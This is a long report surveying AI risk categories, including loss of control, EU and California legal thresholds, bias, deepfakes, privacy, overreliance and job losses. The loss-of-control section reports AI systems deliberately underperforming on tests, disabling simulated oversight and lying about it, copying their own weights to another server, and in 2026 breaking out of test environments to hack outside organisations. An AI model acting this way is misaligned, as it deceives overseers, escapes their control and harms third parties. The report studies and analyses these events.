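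Anthropic's description of its model as too dangerous to release widely is weak evidence of what the model could do, because such a description also advertises the model. Restricting one model still leaves attackers free to use capable models whose weights are public. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can run these offline, where nobody oversees them. Defenders have no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools, which makes these tools harder to adopt.

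### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues count a situation as loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree more about this threat than about biological or cyber threats. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

Loss of control would require three things together. A system would need the capabilities to undermine control, such as planning over long periods, deceiving people and resisting shutdown. It would need a tendency to use them in that way. And people would have to deploy it somewhere it could do damage, for example with access to a power grid or large amounts of computing power.

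The tendency could come from a person who instructs the system to evade control, but the more common worry is misalignment, in which a system pursues something its developers did not intend. To show how this can arise, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin in the same spot. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that location, which during training looked the same as learning to collect the coin.

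Chin distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control. In a gradual loss, people may hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. Developers test mainly for sudden loss, because they can check in a laboratory whether a model deceives its overseers but not whether a society has grown too dependent on AI.

Laboratory tests for loss-of-control risks are less reliable because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. A low score can therefore mean either that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that it behaved differently because it was being tested. This also affects tests for weapons and hacking, because a model that underperforms on one kind of test may do so on another.

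In laboratory settings, models have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. At least one copied what it took to be its own code and weights to a new server. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that such behaviour was still rudimentary and that current systems could not work independently for long enough to cause a real loss of control. But they reported that the length of task agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace it more than triples in a year, so their judgement needs checking against later events.

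On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident", as Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Anthropic then searched the records of more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

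Neither case meets the definition Bengio and colleagues use, since the companies were able to investigate and change their procedures afterwards. Anthropic's incidents also happened in cybersecurity tests, where attacking something may well be the assignment. A model that attacks the wrong target may have misjudged where the exercise ended, which is less sinister than a plan to escape. However, the victims were real, and the companies had not meant their models to attack them. The incidents are even stronger evidence of cyber risk, because models entered the systems of outside organisations without an attacker directing them.

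### From category to legal threshold

Laws must be clear enough for companies to tell whether they are complying. The EU's code of practice names the risks that every company following it must assess. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, instead defines "catastrophic risk" using numerical thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

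| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Most advanced models; the AI Act presumes this above 10^25 training operations | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Weapons | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Expert-level help in creating or releasing such a weapon |
| Cyberattack | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | A cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight |
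| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades the control of its developer or user |
| Manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Not listed |
| Size of harm | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |

Differences in wording affect which cyberattacks the EU code and California's SB 53 cover. If a criminal uses AI-written malware to shut down hospitals across a continent, the EU code covers the attack because the model enabled it. SB 53's clause covers only what a model does without meaningful human oversight, so it would probably not cover the attack if the criminal directed it closely. The clause fits the July incidents better than ordinary cybercrime.

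The legislature chose these figures and changed one of them before passing the law. An earlier version required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and a later analysis gives the final figure of 50. Chin's definition of a catastrophe starts at something like several million deaths, tens of thousands of times higher. A precise number makes the law easier to apply, but counting only single incidents leaves out slower damage. A thousand separate attacks costing $2 million each would total twice California's limit, though each would fall far below it.

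SB 53 also excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook therefore adds no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk relative to existing models as well as other technologies, so under their definition each developer could defend its model by pointing to what its rivals had already released. SB 53 does not allow that defence for information available only from other foundation models.

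The EU code sets no threshold for deaths because it lets each company that signs define levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. The company must justify its choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Signatories must also look for risks beyond those the code names, drawing on a long list of examples that includes discrimination, environmental damage and the concentration of power. Few of these are likely to count in practice, because a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and discrimination, for example, can also result from using an old, simple model.

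Both laws use computing power as a first filter because a company knows the figure before any testing. It is a rough guide to danger, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the EU's threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. California's threshold is ten times higher, and its law applies in full only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

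### Forecasts, company tests and the incidents of 2026

Critics of this category object that much of the harm it covers has not happened, and that most of the evidence about it comes from the companies that sell the models. Some add that the category distracts from harm already happening.

The first complaint has a solid basis. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for some of these risks rests on modelling, controlled experiments and theory. Raman and colleagues note that probability estimates for rare catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad range. Test scores also do not reliably predict what happens after release, which Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Raman and colleagues would build in margins of safety and accept thresholds that are "good, not perfect". The EU code similarly invokes the precautionary principle for risks that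 science cannot yet fully assess.

AI agents carried out documented, unauthorised attacks on outside organisations in 2026, which answers part of this complaint. Nothing comparable has happened with biological weapons, where the case for concern still depends on laboratory results and on how much harm a single successful attack would do. Severe loss of control also remains a forecast, though it is harder to dismiss now that models have left their test environments.

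The same events strengthen the second complaint. OpenAI's own technical report, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), shows that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Anthropic found its three incidents only when it looked for them after OpenAI's disclosure. Both companies published what they found, and the public might otherwise know nothing. But a system that depends on developers noticing their own failures and choosing to reveal them is fragile, particularly when they are racing to release new models.

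The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, days after the two disclosures. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, which Euronews called the first test of enforcement in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By early December it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

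It may not have the authority to do so here, because the AI Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers had already disputed how broadly the act applies, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The code of practice asks companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the act. If the exemption holds, the act might not cover developers while they run the tests meant to keep dangerous models off the market.

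California's law applies more clearly at that stage. Every three months by default, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a break-in like those of July hurt nobody, it would probably have to qualify under a narrower clause on models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk.

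## Bias, misinformation and other harms from everyday use

Other harms come from the ordinary use of existing AI systems, such as software that scores loan applications or a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms. These systems need not be frontier models, and a single mistake rarely approaches California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm usually falls on a particular person or group, so journalists, courts or auditors can often document it case by case.

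There are many real cases of these harms, but it is harder to find out how common the harms are and how much AI added to them.

This category includes both accidents and deliberate acts. An employer may not know that its hiring tool is biased, but someone who makes a deepfake (a realistic fake video, image or recording) of a politician knows that it is false. Bengio and colleagues would put the biased hiring tool under malfunctions and the deepfake under malicious use.

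### Discrimination

A model trained on past decisions learns to repeat them, including the prejudiced ones. Deleting a sensitive detail, such as an applicant's age, often fails to help because other details, such as graduation year, can reveal it. A model can also serve a group badly because its training data contained few examples from that group.

AI models can be less accurate in forms of a language for which there is little data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, describes a Slovenian test of commonsense reasoning in which several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect instead of standard Slovenian. If a public office used such a model to answer queries, people who wrote in dialect would get worse answers than those who wrote in the standard language, even though nobody had decided to treat them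 differently. The test does not show that anyone has lost a benefit or a job this way.

Discrimination in individual decisions is harder to document. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, and the employer usually holds the records that would reveal a pattern. Developers publish little that would help. Almost all leading developers report scores on shared tests of capability, but Stanford HAI found few published results from them on shared tests of fairness, security and truthfulness, though they do run their own tests privately. Fairness is also hard to score in general, because a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit software that diagnoses disease.

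The MIT repository puts toxic content in the same domain as discrimination. In July 2025, after an update relaxed its safety filters, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic abuse and praise for Hitler on the social network X. Users posted screenshots within hours. Offensive output is more public than a biased credit score, so it probably reaches the news and the incident databases much more easily.

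### False information and deepfakes

Chatbots state falsehoods without anyone intending it, because they generate plausible text and some plausible text is untrue. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, and their frequency depends heavily on the task. In one test that Stanford HAI reports, the 15 top models added false information to between 1.8% and 5.4% of document summaries. In another, which asked 6,000 questions on subjects such as law and health, hallucination rates across 26 models ranged from 22% to 94%. The tests score answers differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. But a model summarising an article is given the facts, and a user who has seen it do that well may trust it too much when it has to answer without them.

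Other falsehoods are deliberate. Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 US midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, according to Deck (2026). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads.

The spending figure is a poor measure of how much deception took place. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by October 11. Some videos used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake. But an ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and then delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. More than 70% of the 220 videos did not disclose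 that they used AI.

Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for missing disclosures in these ads. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election. PolitiFact reported that a set of AI ads about Talarico from a group called Citizens for Sanity had gained roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June 22, more than four months before election day.

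None of these figures shows that the ads changed votes, because an impression means only that an ad appeared on a screen. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence that such ads can backfire on the campaigns that run them. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters who recognise an ad as AI may still absorb its false claims. Others may decide to believe nothing, which would make it hard for them to vote on the basis of facts, and this harm would be difficult to trace to any one ad.

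Harm is easier to establish when criminals aim a deepfake at individuals. Stanford HAI describes a case from March 2025 in which fraudsters used AI-generated clips to pose as the Chinese actor Jin Dong. They mostly targeted older women, some of whom sent money. One woman nearly divorced her husband and planned to cross the country to meet the impostor.

### Privacy

A model may memorise personal details from its training data and repeat them to strangers. AI also makes it practical to search photographs, recordings and location data that nobody would have had time to examine by hand.

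The second danger arises even when the technology works as intended. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, the home page of a public register of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, lists the case of a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California. The officer pleaded guilty to illegally searching confidential police databases to track romantic rivals, a former girlfriend and a spouse, and reportedly also used a network of licence-plate cameras to follow a woman and her partners. More accurate cameras would have made this worse. Limiting who may search the records and regularly checking the search logs would have done more to prevent it.

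Recorded incidents suggest that leaks of personal information deserve more attention than researchers have given them. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 869 incidents in the database with the risks in an early version of the MIT repository. Leaks of sensitive information made up 7% of the incidents and attacks on AI systems' security only 1%, although researchers had written about the two equally often.

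Stanford HAI cites studies in which training techniques that improved privacy made models less fair. Developers therefore cannot assume that reducing one harm in this category leaves the others unchanged.

### Overreliance

Overreliance means trusting an AI system more than its output deserves, or depending on it in ways that harm the user. Chatbots write fluently and sound confident even when they are wrong. Checking answers takes time, and people who have checked several without finding a mistake are likely to stop. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, adds that people may give a system undeserved authority or emotional importance if they see it as a person.

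Companion apps, which offer conversation and emotional support, provide some of the most detailed evidence. Stanford HAI describes a study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts posted in an online community for users of Replika, one of these apps. The researchers found six kinds of harm, including verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm and violations of privacy. They also found that users went along with harmful behaviour because they had come to trust the chatbot. Since people choose which conversations to post, the study shows that these harms occur but not how often.

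General-purpose models can also encourage attachment. In a separate test, researchers gave four models 368 prompts like those people send to AI companions. The models reinforced the relationship more often than they set boundaries. They reinforced it in ways such as acting human or agreeing when they should not have, and set boundaries in ways such as directing the user to other people. The balance varied between developers, which suggests that design choices can change it.

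Much of the evidence in medicine is opinion. *Seven deadly sins in artificial intelligence for digital medicine*, a survey of people with an interest in medical AI, found that 84.9% fully agreed that blind trust in AI is a risk, while 53.6% fully agreed about overregulation. Respondents rated seven concerns that the researchers had listed, so the survey does not show whether they would have named blind trust unprompted, or how many patients blind trust has harmed.

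### What incident counts can and cannot measure

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The annual figure was below 100 until 2022. The Costa Mesa case is number 1697, roughly twice the total that Rao and colleagues counted in January 2025. A separate OECD monitor peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month.

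The incident database averaged about 30 incidents a month in 2025. The two sources differ by a factor of more than ten because they collect cases differently. People submit reports to the database and human editors check them, which improves the records but favours English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's monitor automatically gathers news stories in several languages. Neither covers harm that no journalist or contributor noticed.

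A rising incident count does not prove that AI has become more dangerous per use, because far more people use AI than in 2022 and far more reporters write about it. The OECD notes on its own monitor that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. In a survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incident counts also give a misleading advert the same weight as an incident that ruins someone's life.

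The mix of incidents is more informative than the total. Rao and colleagues compared the recorded incidents with the warnings that developers had written for models on Hugging Face:

| Category | Share of recorded incidents | Share of developers' warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 27% | 44% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 3% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 2% | 0.6% |

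Malicious use, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, made up another 22% of incidents but only 4% of developers' warnings. Developers know their models well but seem to think less about what other people will do with them. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model assigned the categories. In a test on the MIT repository, it matched the human labels 83% of the time, and misinformation was one of the categories it confused most.

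The 2% figure almost certainly understates how common overreliance is. Someone who acts on a wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong, and a gradual loss of skill or independence involves no single event for a newspaper to report. Rao and colleagues make a similar point about slow, society-wide harms, and so defend researchers for writing about them more often than the incidents alone would justify.

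Official reporting rules do not yet fill the gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules do not reliably get incidents reported or independently investigated. State officials said that even the widely publicised break-in at Hugging Face fell short of California's threshold for mandatory reporting, so a biased loan decision is unlikely to meet it.

### How governments narrowed their remits

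When the UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test AI, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, The Independent reported. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

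Kyle's main reason was that the institute should concentrate on the most serious risks, particularly those to national security, where AI systems had become clearly more capable over the previous 18 months. The letter also argued that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, and that the country could not gain the benefits of AI without reducing these dangers. Fortune (2025) quoted Kyle linking the change to economic growth as well. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start, which is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description.

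Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was "deeply concerned" by the change, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected that the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory suggested the government was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI. It warned that weaknesses in these models themselves threaten national security.

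Kyle wrote that other parts of the department were dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI safely. But he named no other body that would test frontier models for bias. The government also created a team on criminal misuse and listed fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. The institute's remit therefore still covered everyday harm by criminals, but not unfair decisions by employers, banks and public offices.

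The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Lutnick argued that officials had held innovators back by using national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Carvao (2025) found the statement somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick promised to free innovators from standards imposed in the name of national security while holding AI systems to national security standards.

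"Demonstrable" is an odd word for separating the risks on the American list from discrimination and fraud, which have hundreds of recorded incidents, while the evidence on biological weapons comes from laboratories. The listed risks stand out because they concern national security, and a government can reasonably want one small agency to specialise in that. But the public may learn less than it did even about these risks. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing the results of its tests of frontier models.

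The EU's AI Act still covers discrimination, but the EU has postponed the duties meant to prevent it. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments that year moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready.

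The postponement gave the supplier of a biased hiring tool 16 more months before the act's checks on data and risk applied. A rejected applicant can still sue under equality law, but must first suspect the software. The postponed duties would have required the supplier to look for bias. The rules on the most capable general-purpose models still became enforceable on the original date.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

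Some researchers think that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms like these. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Researchers such as Alex Hanna and Emily Bender also argue that a focus on speculative dangers suits technology companies.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps. Talk of extinction supposedly makes AI sound powerful, which increases hype and investment. It also supposedly makes technology executives more prominent in public debate, where they can argue for regulating themselves. Both effects would leave less attention for the harm AI is doing now.

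The paper doubts most of these links. It argues that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and that the surge may have caused the fears rather than the reverse. Even if fear did attract investors, it would not follow that anyone did less about bias. The paper concedes, however, that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

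Others deny that the two concerns compete. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make existential risks worse. For example, people who no longer trust the news might ignore good advice in a pandemic. On that view, work on misinformation also reduces the chance of catastrophe. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* makes a similar argument, though its title limits the claim to "usually".

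In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether readers are in fact distracted. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the UK). They assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, about immediate harms such as bias, or about the benefits of AI. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

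People who read about catastrophe rated AI's capability to cause one about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first study it rose slightly. In the second, ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for testing many hypotheses. This is the only finding that suggests reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, and it did not recur in the third and largest study, where participants in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

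The experiments make a simple version of the distraction argument hard to defend, at least as it applies to ordinary readers. But participants saw only five headlines, far less than years of news coverage, and they came from an online survey panel balanced for ideology and gender but not for everything else. After the first study, the researchers also realised that their question about capability might be mixing likelihood with impact, so they separated the two in later studies.

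*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a message test by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), also suggests that the public pays limited attention to the risk of extinction. Among 1,063 respondents, concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. The paper argues that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public engagement. If so, they are unlikely to have distracted people much from other concerns.

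The complaint is stronger when applied to institutions, which have fixed budgets and few experts. A laboratory that assigns staff to biological weapons risks has fewer people left to test for bias, whereas a reader can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* therefore treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as a question that Hoes and Gilardi did not settle.

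The changes in London and Washington show that institutions do drop subjects, but they are poor evidence that fear of extinction was the cause. Kyle mentioned possible danger from the models themselves, but the letter gave far more space to crime and national security. Lutnick did not mention extinction in his statement and complained of too much regulation.

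## Risks to jobs, competition and the wider economy

Suppose an insurer installs an AI system that settles simple claims quickly and accurately, and then stops hiring junior claims handlers. The software works as intended and nobody has misused it. Young applicants can look elsewhere if only one insurer does this, but if most employers of office staff do it within a few years, there may be no junior office jobs left to apply for.

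Economic harms like these are hard to place in classifications based on who is to blame or what went wrong, because the harms grow as the software improves. Testing before release helps little, since even a model's scores on real office tasks may not reliably predict what happens to employment or wages, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

Most schemes therefore put economic risks in a category for broad social effects: "systemic risks" in Bengio and colleagues' scheme, "secondary risks" in China's framework, and the "socioeconomic and environmental" domain in the MIT repository. The EU's AI Act has no risk tier for software that displaces workers.

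The category of systemic risks has also shrunk. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the first international safety report, notes that the report's systemic risks also included a global divide in AI research, as well as market concentration and single points of failure. Under the same heading, the 2026 edition has sections only on labour markets and human autonomy. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions concentration of power in a foreword, but no section covers it.

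### Fewer jobs and fewer hires

AI usually takes over some of the tasks in a job before it takes over the whole job, and the effect on employment and wages depends on which tasks it automates first. According to research that Bengio and colleagues cite, automating the expert tasks lets less skilled people do the job, so employment grows and wages fall. Automating the simple tasks raises the skill required and the pay, but reduces employment. Beginners also learn by doing the simple tasks, so employers could end up short of experienced staff some years later.

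American data fit the second pattern. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit. According to the report, the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that the missing jobs were mostly due to employers hiring fewer people, rather than to layoffs.

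The fall of 700,000 was measured, but the gap of 1.5 million is an estimate that assumes the old trend would have continued without AI. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. RAISE US also has an interest in the subject. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) describes its purpose as helping workers to "train, transition, and thrive", and the staffing firm Kelly Services names Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation among its backers. Companies that sell AI have reason to advertise its power, but also to present the damage as something training can fix.

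A US Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), comes closer to identifying a cause by comparing industries within states according to how much of their work AI could do. After adjustment for other factors, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but stayed stable in less exposed industries. The paper attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to changes in interest rate policy. The rest includes any effect of AI, along with other causes.

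The timing doesn't fit a simple AI explanation well. Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have reorganised their work around it, though some may have held back in anticipation. The paper also finds some evidence that trends had shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic, and considers remote work as one possible reason. But hiring of young people fell abruptly compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries, which interest rates alone don't easily explain.

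Studies of the whole workforce find much smaller effects. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, cites a June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab that found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment or unemployment. The International Labour Organization, the UN's agency for work, concluded the same month that large-scale displacement remained limited. These results are consistent with a bad job market for beginners, because workers in their early twenties in occupations exposed to AI are a small part of the workforce. Bengio and colleagues report that employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

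Economists at the bank RBC think it is too early to blame AI for a lasting change in the labour market. They argue that if AI were doing the work of the missing employees, output per worker should be rising fast, as it did when computers and the internet spread and annual growth exceeded 3%. It grew at an annualised rate of only 0.8% in the latest quarter they examined. This test is reasonable for the economy as a whole, but it could easily miss a change confined to junior office jobs.

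AI probably accounts for some of the fall in hiring of young office workers, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. Most researchers know which occupations AI could affect but not which employers use it, so a firm that has never bought an AI tool can still count as "exposed". Freelance platforms give clearer evidence, because clients there can change what they buy within weeks. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, writing jobs on a platform fell by 2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. Another found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%.

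### Call centres

Customer service is a good place to look for job losses because chatbots are best at answering routine questions. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an analysis by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts the number of call-centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009.

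Call-centre employment began to decline in rich countries as chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, it used to rise and fall with other office and administrative jobs, but after ChatGPT's release it stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slump is therefore unlikely to be the cause, though other changes specific to call centres could be.

The totals also don't show what happens to the people who leave. Among those who moved to new jobs in the middle-income countries, only 10.8% went into technical support, software and similar roles, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Call centres had been one of the more dependable ways into formal office work in these countries, particularly for women and young people.

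In the Philippines, one of the industry's main locations, contact centres and business process firms added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million, according to the country's industry association. This doesn't refute Revelio's count, because the figures include back-office work and stop at the end of 2025. Punongbayan adds that AI could still have displaced workers, since hiring might have been stronger without it. The industry has cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million, but Punongbayan thinks this looks partly like a correction of ambitious expectations.

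AI could move jobs to the Philippines. Fortune (2026) cites research in which an automatic translation feature on eBay increased exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggests that something similar is now happening with labour, as software makes it easier to work across languages. Bengio and colleagues describe an opposite effect, in which companies have less reason to send work abroad once automation at home becomes cheap enough. If Harrington is right, some of the jobs lost in rich countries are gained elsewhere, so counting jobs only in rich countries or only elsewhere will mislead.

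### Wealth and power in a few companies

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* explains why so few companies build the leading general-purpose models. Developing one could already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for computing power, skilled staff and data. The leaders also have self-reinforcing advantages. For example, a company with many customers has more money to spend on its next model, which attracts more customers.

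Market concentration can do harm by giving a few companies great influence over how everyone else uses AI. It may also move income from workers to shareholders. When an insurer replaces junior claims handlers with AI, part of the saving goes to its owners and part to the company that supplies the model. Bengio and colleagues consider such a shift possible, and note that current systems seem mainly to benefit high earners in office jobs. The market's concentration is well documented, but its effect on inequality is still mostly a forecast. Having few sellers also doesn't prove that customers are losing out, because a few large firms can compete hard.

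Shared dependence on one supplier is a more immediate danger. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British finance, compares the situation to a monoculture, in which one disease can destroy a whole crop. If many banks use one model to detect fraud and it fails, they are all exposed at the same time. Each bank may have chosen the best product and drawn up a sensible backup plan without knowing that its competitors plan to switch to the same backup. Only someone who can see the whole sector could spot this. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified this concentration as one way AI adoption could threaten the financial system.

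### Dependence on the investment boom

AI could also damage the economy by disappointing investors. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), a post for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes AI investment as an important support for the world economy. If that investment falters, the prices of AI-related assets could fall sharply.

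Vamvakidis and Wu are particularly worried about circular financing. In a simple version, a chipmaker buys shares in an AI developer, which promises to buy the chipmaker's products. The promise raises the chipmaker's expected sales, and investors may bid up its shares. If the developer can't find enough customers, the chipmaker loses both the value of its investment and the sales it expected. Vamvakidis and Wu cite a review of 14 such deals since 2023, which involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised revenue.

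When companies borrow to invest in AI, their lenders share the risk. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that large technology firms (hyperscalers) would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. That would be around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, a large share for one purpose, though most corporate borrowing would still be unrelated to AI.

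The crash is a scenario, although the deals and the bonds are real. The IMF's stress test gives some idea of how well banks could cope with a severe shock, whatever its cause. In that test, banks holding 22% of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. This is another unusual use of "AI risk", because the harm would come from investors' bets on AI rather than from anything an AI system did.

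### Ordinary policy or a security threat?

Many economists see disruption as an unavoidable part of a transition that governments already know how to manage. They point out that earlier waves of automation caused serious hardship for displaced workers, but that strong growth in real wages followed for many people. *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. About 11 million workers in declining occupations might still have to change jobs, though the estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending partly on how fast employers automate.

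On this view, the main problem is moving people from the old jobs to the new ones. Only about one in seven of those workers could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require credentials or certificates. A government could pay for courses and remove needless licensing rules. However, studies of retraining have found mixed results, so it is a weaker remedy than its popularity suggests.

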